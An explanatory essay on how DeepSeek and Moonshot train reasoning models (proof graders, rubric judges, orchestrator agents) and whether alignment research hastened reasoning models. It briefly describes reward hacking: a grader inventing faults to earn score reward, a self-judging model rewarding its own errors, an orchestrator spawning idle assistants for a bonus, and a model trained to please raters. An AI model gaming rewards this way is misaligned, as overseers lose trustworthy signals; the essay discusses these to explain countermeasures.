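In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues turned to proofs, which R1's training had left out. They wanted a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which a proof checker like Lean can't read. Matching final answers didn't help, because a theorem often has no number to match. Models trained to match final answers also judged proofs poorly, often accepting ones with obvious flaws.

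The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a grader that lists a proof's faults and predicts the expert's score. If the expert gave s and the grader predicts s′, the grader's reward is

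R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This reward has a loophole, because a grader can correctly give a bad proof 0 but invent the faults it reports. The experts also scored the grader's written analyses, and the researchers trained a second model to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by this second model's verdict, so an accurate score with invented faults received little reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But those quality figures came from the second model, whose verdicts the grader had been trained on, so expert ratings would be better evidence.

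The grader then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own work, and its reward was

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its self-assessment)

If the grader gives a proof 0, the model earns 0.24 for admitting the failure and explaining the faults correctly, but nothing for declaring the proof perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1, so the model does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes. The engineers also put the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" in the instructions.

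### From expert labels to automatic ones

As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and experts needed more time to find them. The researchers began to run the grader several times on each proof and show the experts the possible faults it reported. For a while, a person judged each proof with the help of several copies of a model, and the model learned to reproduce the person's judgment. This is very close to Christiano's proposal, although the experts marked proofs rather than splitting up questions.

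Shao and colleagues then automated the experts' part:

1. The grader analyzes a new proof many times independently.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, several runs of the checking model vote on whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive the vote, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.
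5. The next version of the grader trains on these labels.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely.

For example, suppose the grader detects a particular flaw in 20 percent of its readings. If 16 copies each read the work once, at least one will detect the flaw about 97 percent of the time. Their combined readings produce a label without an answer key, and training on that label makes the grader more likely to detect such flaws in a single reading.

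Like amplification, the procedure can train a model on its own mistakes. In the addition example, one copy's mistake ended up in the training data. Here, if every copy overlooks a flaw, the proof gets a score of 1 and the next grader learns that the flawed proof is correct. The researchers reported that their automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human competitor. Human experts marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the grader. The model needed a great deal of computation to achieve them. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and could write 512 revisions per round for up to 16 rounds, guided by the reported faults. It still struggled with the hardest olympiad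 problems.

Proofs don't strictly need a method like this. Shao and colleagues note that another system, Seed-Prover, also solved five of the six olympiad problems, using formal proofs that a proof checker can verify. They also cite DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an earlier DeepSeek system for formal proofs that used reinforcement learning to break theorems into subgoals. A team can sometimes make a task checkable by having the answer written in a formal language, but nobody has such a language for checking an essay or a transit plan.

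### Rewards from written rubrics

For open-ended tasks, researchers increasingly used rubrics, which list separate criteria for a good answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats RLVR as the simplest kind of rubric, with a single criterion: whether the answer matches a known one. Adding criteria with different weights allows partial credit. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about medication and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria would earn 7 out of 10.

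Rubrics are useful in mathematics too. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics that penalize spurious reasoning steps, which a reward based only on the final answer would miss. It also reports that combining verifiable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone. Some researchers have therefore returned to supervising the reasoning steps, which R1-Zero's engineers had left unsupervised.

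A rubric divides up the judging, whereas amplification divides up the task. In amplification, the overseer decides what to ask as the work proceeds and can react to the replies. Whoever writes a rubric has to set the standard in advance, and in recent systems from DeepSeek and Moonshot, a model then applies it.

DeepSeek made this part of its main product with V4, released on April 24, 2026, according to a model card from DeepSeek (2026). R1's training used separate preference models that gave each answer a single number. For V4, the engineers dropped such models and had V4 itself judge answers to hard-to-check questions using rubrics. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reinforcement learning trains the same network to write and judge answers, and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust but gives no figures for this in its description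 of the method.

Iterated amplification has a steady standard because the person stays the same while the model improves, but V4's judge changes along with the answers it judges. If the network wrongly rates some kind of answer as good, it may both write and reward it. Moonshot had a similar concern about its own model judges. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that the company used several alternative rubrics to make it harder for the model to exploit any one of them.

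V4's training also ends with distillation, but this has little to do with Christiano's version. The engineers trained more than ten specialist models, including ones for mathematics and programming, and then trained a single model to match their word-by-word predictions in order to combine their skills in one network. Christiano's distillation teaches a model to do quickly what a slower team does, whereas each of V4's teachers was a single model.

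### Training a model to split up work

*Kimi K2.5* describes the clearest recent example of explicit task decomposition. Moonshot trained a model as an orchestrator that plans a task, creates assistants, gives them subtasks and combines their results. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an "agent swarm" by this arrangement. The orchestrator's duties are close to those of the overseer in amplification. According to the announcement on the Kimi website, K2.5 could direct up to 100 assistants through up to 1,500 steps without predefined roles.

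The assistants were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, with smaller models standing in for them at the start of training. Only the orchestrator learned. If a whole team learns from one final score, the training algorithm can't easily tell who deserves the credit, since an assistant may have made a mistake even when the final answer is right. The orchestrator's reward was

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

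where r_perf scores the final result. The r_parallel term pays for creating assistants, because otherwise the orchestrator could settle into doing everything alone. It could then collect that bonus by creating assistants with nothing useful to do, so r_finish pays for completed subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, which left only the score for the result.

The engineers limited the number of steps a task could take, counting only the slowest assistant in each group. If the orchestrator spends one step assigning work to three assistants that need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the task counts as 41 steps. If it divides the same 62 steps of work into 21, 21 and 20, the count falls to 22. The orchestrator therefore gains by dividing work evenly, but gains little by creating more assistants if the longest job stays the same length.

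The table shows percentage scores for K2.5 working alone and with assistants.

| Test | Alone | With assistants |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts on the web) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test of large, divisible tasks | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the team of agents reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as one agent. The BrowseComp result is less impressive than it looks, because K2.5 scored 74.9 alone when it could discard old material as its context filled up. Dividing the job may have helped mainly by keeping each agent's context short, and *Kimi K2.5* presents the swarm partly as a way to manage context.

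Moonshot wanted to save time and get around context limits, not to judge answers that people can't check. Its engineers wrote tasks that were hard for one agent to finish within the step limit, but they didn't tell the orchestrator to divide them. The orchestrator learned from scores for the results which divisions worked. Moonshot also doesn't describe training a single model to give the team's answer directly.

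It is hard to know how common such training is. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found only one industrial system in its collection, K2.5, whose makers had publicly disclosed training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning. Moonshot advertised 300 assistants and 4,000 steps for K2.6, but the survey treats these figures as evidence about the product rather than about its training.

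### Which ingredients came back

| Ingredient | DeepSeek's proof grader | V4's rubric-guided judge | K2.5's orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human overseer | Experts at first; models in the last two rounds | A model, with few human annotations | A model directs the work |
| Explicit task decomposition | Only of the checking, in a pattern people fixed | Only of the standard for judging | Yes, chosen by the model |
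| Separate copies doing parts of the work | Yes, to look for faults | Not part of the method | Yes, fixed earlier versions |
| Supervision of steps | The grader criticizes steps but gives one score | Possible through a rubric | A temporary bonus for finished subtasks |
| Learning from an amplified version of itself | Yes | Only loosely | Only loosely |
| No outside measure of success | True of the automatic labels | Largely true | No, since the result earns a score |

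DeepSeek's engineers also imposed a small amount of decomposition on V4. For its most thorough reasoning mode, they instructed the model to "comprehensively decompose the problem" but let it choose the parts. R1-Zero's template had no such instruction.

Neither the *DeepSeekMath-V2* paper nor the *Kimi K2.5* report cites work on amplification. The distillation section of *DeepSeek-V4* credits papers from 2024 and 2025. This could be a second case of engineers reaching the ideas independently, because the ideas are natural responses to their problems. It makes sense to have several readers look for faults when nobody can check an answer directly, and to divide a job that is too big for one worker.

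The missing citations are only moderate evidence of independence, though. Zhihong Shao, the first author of *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had led the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper, which discussed OpenAI's alignment work on weak supervisors. Moonshot's report cites Anthropic's accounts of building multi-agent systems, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, co-wrote the 2018 amplification paper. Either team could have picked up ideas through these connections, but nothing in the papers shows that they did.

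### Did labs choose RLVR because amplification failed?

People who hoped for amplification might conclude from the success of RLVR that language models may still reason too poorly for repeated amplification to improve them much, even after training on almost everything people have written. If so, companies turned to checkable answers because they had no better way to continue. The cause might be today's models, human reasoning, or reasoning itself, if no reasoner can improve without limit just by thinking more.

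Reasoning has at least one such limit, because it can't replace missing evidence. A team of copies with a fixed set of weather measurements can't forecast indefinitely far ahead, since small errors in the measurements grow until they ruin the forecast. Running an experiment also often takes less work than deducing its result. This is a serious objection to using amplification to answer every question, but a weaker one in mathematics, where a proof needs no new measurements.

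On problems shortlisted for the 2024 olympiad, the proofs from DeepSeek's proof writer kept improving as the researchers allowed more rounds of self-criticism, up to the eight attempts they tested. The grader measured this gain, but the experts' marks on the contest proofs also suggest that extra rounds of checking and revision can help a model do much better than it does in a single attempt, though they don't show how far the process can go.

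The historical part of the gloomy argument is weaker. DeepSeek reported failed attempts at process rewards and tree search, but its papers don't mention trying amplification. A lab might also choose RLVR because checking against an answer key is easy and gives a clear signal. RLVR's popularity is therefore little evidence that amplification would have failed.

### Is RLVR itself a form of amplification?

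A more hopeful reply is that RLVR already does much of what amplification was meant to do. A model takes a long time to work something out, then trains to work it out faster, and much of the capability gain comes from this.

Cotra's formula for amplification, A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)), makes the similarity easy to see. If you replace the human H with an automatic checker V, you get a fair outline of RLVR:

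A ← Distill(Amplify(V, A))

The model makes many attempts, V identifies the right ones, and training makes the model more likely to succeed on its first attempt. GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely, so it isn't pure imitation, but the loop has the same structure.

"Faster" here must mean fewer attempts, because R1-Zero's individual answers became much longer during training. Moonshot has since also trained models to think for less time, using a method called Toggle that alternates between normal training and training with a length limit. The limit for each question is based on the lengths of the model's own correct answers and applies only if the model already gets that question right often enough. In a test on an earlier Kimi model, Toggle shortened outputs by 25 to 30 percent with almost no loss in performance. This is close to distillation in Christiano's sense, because the model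 learns to reach the same answers with less deliberation.

The loop can only speed up discoveries the model makes in the first place. When there are too many approaches to try them all, the model needs some sense of which are promising. Training on the large supply of checkable problems in mathematics and programming may teach it this within the range of human skill and somewhat beyond, but it isn't clear how much further such training can take it.

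The main difference between the two loops is that V can't do everything H was supposed to do. A checker can confirm that a sum is 36, but it can't decide which questions are worth asking, weigh one consideration against another, or flag that a correct program also does something harmful. In amplification, those judgments define the goal, and the safety argument depends on someone trustworthy making them in every iteration. A loop that has only a checker, such as AlphaGo Zero's, therefore doesn't count as amplification.

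By this standard, RLVR is a form of expert iteration rather than amplification. These systems came closest to having a trusted overseer midway through DeepSeek's work on proofs, when experts judged each case with help from copies of the grader. DeepSeek introduced that arrangement to save the experts' time and dropped it once the models could produce the labels without the experts.

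## How inevitable was the method?

Sociologists of science call it multiple discovery when people working separately reach the same result, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus and Scheele and Priestley did with oxygen. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. They thought inventions depended heavily on what a culture already had, and asked whether the steamboat was inevitable once people had boats and steam engines. In 1961, Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries made by one person would also have been made by rivals if they hadn't seen the first publication and stopped.

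R1's method seems like one that others would have found, because it combined a base model with a kind of reinforcement learning already in use. But discoveries made close together may share a cause. New conditions in the field may have made both discoveries likely, or news of the first may have prompted the second. If conditions had changed, anyone working in the field had a good chance of finding the method. If news of the first discovery prompted the second, the second is weak evidence that anyone else would have looked without that news.

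### Counting from o1

DeepSeek published GRPO seven months before OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, and used it with a proof checker one month before the announcement. o1's announcement can't have influenced either, but it could have sped up the releases that followed. R1-Lite-Preview came 69 days later, Tülu 3 after 70 days, QwQ-32B-Preview after 77, R1 and Kimi k1.5 after 130, and SimpleRL after 135.

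Five teams released such work within 135 days. Such a tight cluster suggests a common cause, so it doesn't prove that the method was about to appear anyway. Suppose each team had a 10 percent chance of releasing this kind of work in any 135-day period. The chance of all five doing so in the same period would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If some event raised each team's chance to 70 percent, the chance of all five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. These made-up numbers exaggerate the contrast, since the five teams are on the list only because they released something. Even so, coincidence is a poor explanation for the cluster.

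The common cause could have been either the news about o1 or the arrival of better base models. Alibaba released its Qwen2.5 models a week after o1, and SimpleRL and most of the later replications used them. o1 and Qwen2.5 came out so close together that we can't tell from the release dates which was the cause.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the main reinforcement learning run took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and about 80 for R1, less than 12 days in all. A team that already had the algorithm could have started after o1 and finished well within the 130 days between o1 and R1. But DeepSeek had first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which failed, before moving to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and finally 671 billion. It also tried and abandoned process rewards and tree search. That is a lot of work for 130 days, so some of it probably came before o1.

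The 32-billion-parameter model was apparently Qwen2.5-32B, since the paper cites the same source for it as for the Qwen models used in distillation. DeepSeek couldn't have downloaded that model until a week after o1 was announced. Its researchers also write that promising results with a model of about 30 billion parameters gave them the confidence to scale up to full size. If this was the same model, DeepSeek had its algorithm before o1 but decided to spend heavily on it afterward. That would fit an earlier success on Qwen2-Math-7B, the small model that DeepSeek may have trained before the announcement.

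Without R1, the basic recipe for training a reasoning model with outcome rewards would still have become public, because Moonshot published it on the same day as DeepSeek. It might have spread more slowly without the models that DeepSeek let anyone download. It is much less clear what would have happened without o1. That depends partly on whether the base models the method needed had only just become available.

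### Did the method have to wait for better models?

Six months before o1, Havrilla, Du and colleagues, a team mostly at Meta, tried something close to R1's method on Llama 2, an older family of models (*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). They gave the model one point for a correct final answer to a grade-school math problem. They compared PPO with expert iteration, and also tried rewarding steps that matched a reference solution.

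The table gives results on GSM8K for models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

| Training | Right on one attempt (7B / 13B) | Right at least once in 96 attempts (7B / 13B) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | 41% / 48% | 72% / 84% |
| PPO, rewarding the final answer | 44% / 51% | 77% / 85% |
| PPO, also rewarding matching steps | 43% / 50% | 71% / 81% |
| Expert iteration | 48% / 53% | 80% / 88% |

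The gains were small, and expert iteration stopped improving after two rounds. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that the models explored little beyond the kinds of solutions they had already learned from the worked examples, and that this was a major obstacle to further progress. A reader in March 2024 could reasonably have decided that outcome rewards weren't worth a large training run.

Llama 2 was right 41 percent of the time, which gave the algorithm plenty to reward, so a shortage of right answers can't explain the disappointing result. More likely, too few of those answers came from better methods, such as checking a result or starting again. Later experiments found the same weakness in a newer Llama model and fixed it by first training the model on examples of those habits.

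*DeepSeek-R1* reports a related problem with DeepSeek's small models. As their responses grew longer, they began to repeat themselves and couldn't use the extra length to get more answers right. It seems that for the method to work, a base model must solve some of the training problems, and some of its correct solutions must use reasoning worth reinforcing.

How often a model has to succeed is a matter of arithmetic. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one right answer in n attempts is

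1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question, and its base model started at 15.6 percent on the 2024 AIME, so the formula gives a 1 − 0.844¹⁶, or 93 percent, chance that at least one attempt is correct. The table applies the formula to several base models, using DeepSeek's figures for its own model and SimpleRL-Zoo's for the other real models.

| Base model | AIME before training | Chance of a right answer in 16 attempts | Attempts needed for a 93% chance | AIME after training |
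|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 15.6% | 93% | 16 | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8.6% | 76% | 30 | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5% | 52% | 58 | 27.2% |
| Hypothetical weak model | 1% | 15% | 265 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 3% | 1,329 | 0.2% |

These chances are upper limits because they treat every problem as equally hard. A model that always solved 5 of the 30 AIME problems and never solved the other 25 would score about 17 percent, but GRPO would give it no training signal because the answers in each group would be all correct or all wrong.

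The table also shows why there is no sharp threshold. The 1 percent model needs about 17 times as many attempts as DeepSeek's. That takes much more compute but is still possible, and the model's trainers could start with easier questions, as the small replications did.

The wait for better base models therefore explains part of the delay, but how much depends on the lab. Researchers who could use only Llama 2 would have struggled to discover the method in 2023. DeepSeek's 230-billion-parameter model was apparently DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, so the company had a strong enough model at least four months before o1. OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write solutions for its process-reward research by May 2023, 16 months before o1, so if GPT-4 was strong enough, something other than the base model delayed OpenAI.

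### Why nobody did it sooner

By the end of 2022, PPO was five years old, STaR was public, and DeepMind had tried STaR's loop on a much larger model. Nobody announced a large-scale version for almost two more years, which is odd if these parts made the method inevitable.

This gap may be shorter than it looks, because companies don't announce experiments when they start them. OpenAI must have worked on o1 for some time before September 2024, and other labs may have had similar projects. But the published evidence, much of which favored process rewards, also discouraged people from trying the method. Short runs on weak models produced small gains, and someone had to pay for a long run on a strong model to find out that the gains could be much larger.

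Other large labs also took months to respond to o1. Google released its first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, in December 2024, a little over three months after o1. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, more than five months after o1. These delays might suggest that neither company was close to releasing a similar model when o1 came out. But launch dates also depend on safety testing and business decisions, and Anthropic had reported success with such training by January.

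Five months is short compared with the years since STaR. Labs could evidently move fast once they knew a competitor had succeeded. This speed makes it likely that somebody would have developed the method eventually, since several organizations had the skills and computing power, but we can't infer from it how long they would have waited to try without o1.

### Did alignment researchers speed things up?

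Alignment researchers have long defended their own work on AI capabilities by arguing that the advances were inevitable. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo argues that "someone else will do it" was often motivated reasoning, and he suspects that the team behind ChatGPT reasoned this way. Yet the competitors most likely to build a similar chatbot were DeepMind and Anthropic, where researchers who also cared about alignment could make the same excuse.

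Merton's problem also applies to chatbots. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all built chatbots with RLHF in 2022, but because the labs shared people and ideas, this is weaker evidence that the chatbot was inevitable than it would be if they had worked independently. Geoffrey Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and pushed his new colleagues to take language models seriously, and Anthropic's founders had also come from OpenAI.

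Ngo mentions reasoning models only once, in a hypothetical. Ngo writes that if people had tried to automate alignment research a few years earlier, it is easy to picture them inventing reasoning models in the process. Ngo uses the example to warn about what alignment research might produce, and doesn't claim that it produced o1 or R1. No one in the replies traces either model to iterated amplification.

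Ngo's history suggests a less direct route, through base models. *What just happened?* describes how Amodei pushed OpenAI to scale up its language models, arguing in part that alignment research needed stronger ones. At DeepMind, Irving helped start Gopher, the company's first large language model, in 2020. ChatGPT then drew many billions of dollars into the field. If reasoning training required strong base models, anyone who sped up their development may have brought reasoning training forward too. Some of these people had worked on amplification, but this route doesn't depend on amplification itself.

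Paul Christiano has defended his work on RLHF by arguing that it added little to the excitement over ChatGPT. In a passage that Ngo quotes, Christiano says he thinks the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had instead trained the model to imitate good conversations. He also argues that avoiding RLHF would have hidden what models could do, and that progress would have been slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt when people realized their mistake.

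Ngo answers with a result from InstructGPT, in which people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 trained only by imitation. But Beth Barnes, another researcher, pointed out to Ngo that the smaller model had been trained to please the people doing the judging. In the comments on *What just happened?*, Ngo accepts that allowing for this could greatly reduce the smaller model's apparent advantage.

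For R1, whether RLHF led people to try reinforcement learning on reasoning matters more than whether ChatGPT needed RLHF. It did in at least one case, as Havrilla and colleagues write that the success of RLHF inspired their experiments. But expert iteration, which came from board games, worked best in those experiments. Their work therefore suggests that RLHF encouraged researchers to try reinforcement learning on reasoning, but not that they needed RLHF's algorithm.

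The ease of the replications is another reason to think alignment research added little. Several algorithms worked, which makes it hard to see any one contribution as essential. But a method can be much easier to copy than to find. The DAPO team had a reason to keep going after its poor first result because it knew DeepSeek's score on the same base model. A team without that target might have given up.

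### Ideas that people kept to themselves

The discussion under *What just happened?* includes evidence about inevitability from people who had relevant ideas and chose not to publicize them. A member of a research group in Prague recalls that at a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed how language models were limited because they lacked the space to think that pen and paper give people. The group wrote nothing about it, because giving models that space seemed an obvious way to advance capabilities, and went back to theory. The commenter complains that nobody gets credit for steps they don't take.

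Ngo also says that a researcher known as Janus knew how to prompt a model for a chain of thought more than a year before the technique became mainstream. Janus apparently kept fairly quiet about it for fear of speeding up AI. One commenter had urged EleutherAI, an open research collective, not to publicize the technique, but is no longer sure that this made any difference.

If these recollections are right, chain-of-thought prompting is a better example of multiple discovery than the rush of models after o1, since the people who found it later weren't responding to an announcement. Some of its discoverers kept quiet about it, which delayed it by a year or so at most. But anyone with access to a language model could stumble on a better prompt in an afternoon. A long reinforcement learning run may be much less inevitable, because it needs money, engineers and a manager willing to approve it.

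Several commenters rejected Ngo's charge of motivated reasoning. One thought honest disagreement about how AI would develop explained most of the behavior. This commenter gave no calculation but put the safety community's total effect on AI progress at no more than 24 to 48 months, because other organizations had been scaling up since 2012. Another argued that Ngo needed to estimate how much harm the acceleration had done before condemning the choices that led to it.

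Ngo replied that such an estimate would depend on counterfactuals too hard to evaluate, and proposed treating appeals to them as rationalization by default. That might be a sensible rule for deciding whom to trust, but it can't settle the historical question. A person can have a selfish reason to believe that someone else would have done the work and still be right. Anyone who says that alignment researchers made reasoning models arrive sooner is also relying on the same kind of counterfactual.

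### What it would take to prove "months earlier"

To show that a team brought the method forward by some number of months, you need to know when the next team would have found it. Suppose k teams are working independently, and each would take τ months on average, with the same chance of success every month. The first success then comes after τ/k months on average. Without one of the teams, it would come after τ/(k − 1), so the time saved by having that team is

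τ/(k − 1) − τ/k = τ / (k(k − 1))

If τ is 24 months and there are five teams, each team saves only 1.2 months. With three teams, each saves 4 months, and with two, each saves 12. With only one team, the formula doesn't apply, because nobody else would have found the method.

How much o1 changed the method's timing depends on whether the five teams that followed it were independent. If all five would have pursued outcome rewards without hearing from OpenAI, o1 made little difference, but if only DeepSeek would have, OpenAI may have brought the method forward by a year. The release dates are the same in both cases, so they can't show which is true.

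The effect of a contribution such as RLHF also depends on whether other work was waiting for it. Suppose a lab needs both an algorithm, which is ready in February, and a strong base model, which is ready in May, so it starts training in May. If the algorithm had taken three months longer, the lab would still have started in May. If it had taken nine months longer, the lab would have started in November, a delay of only six months. Any delay to the base model, however, would have delayed the start by the same amount. Someone who claims that RLHF sped up R1 by six months therefore has to show that, without RLHF, the algorithm would have been ready that much later than everything else R1 needed.

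The most useful evidence would be dated training logs and requests for computing power from before September 12, 2024. If DeepSeek and Google had both already set aside chips for a long run with outcome rewards, o1 probably saved them a few months at most. If no other lab had, the case for a longer delay without o1 would be much stronger. To measure how much alignment research contributed, you would also need records of what those teams lacked and when they could have got it elsewhere. None of the companies has published such records.
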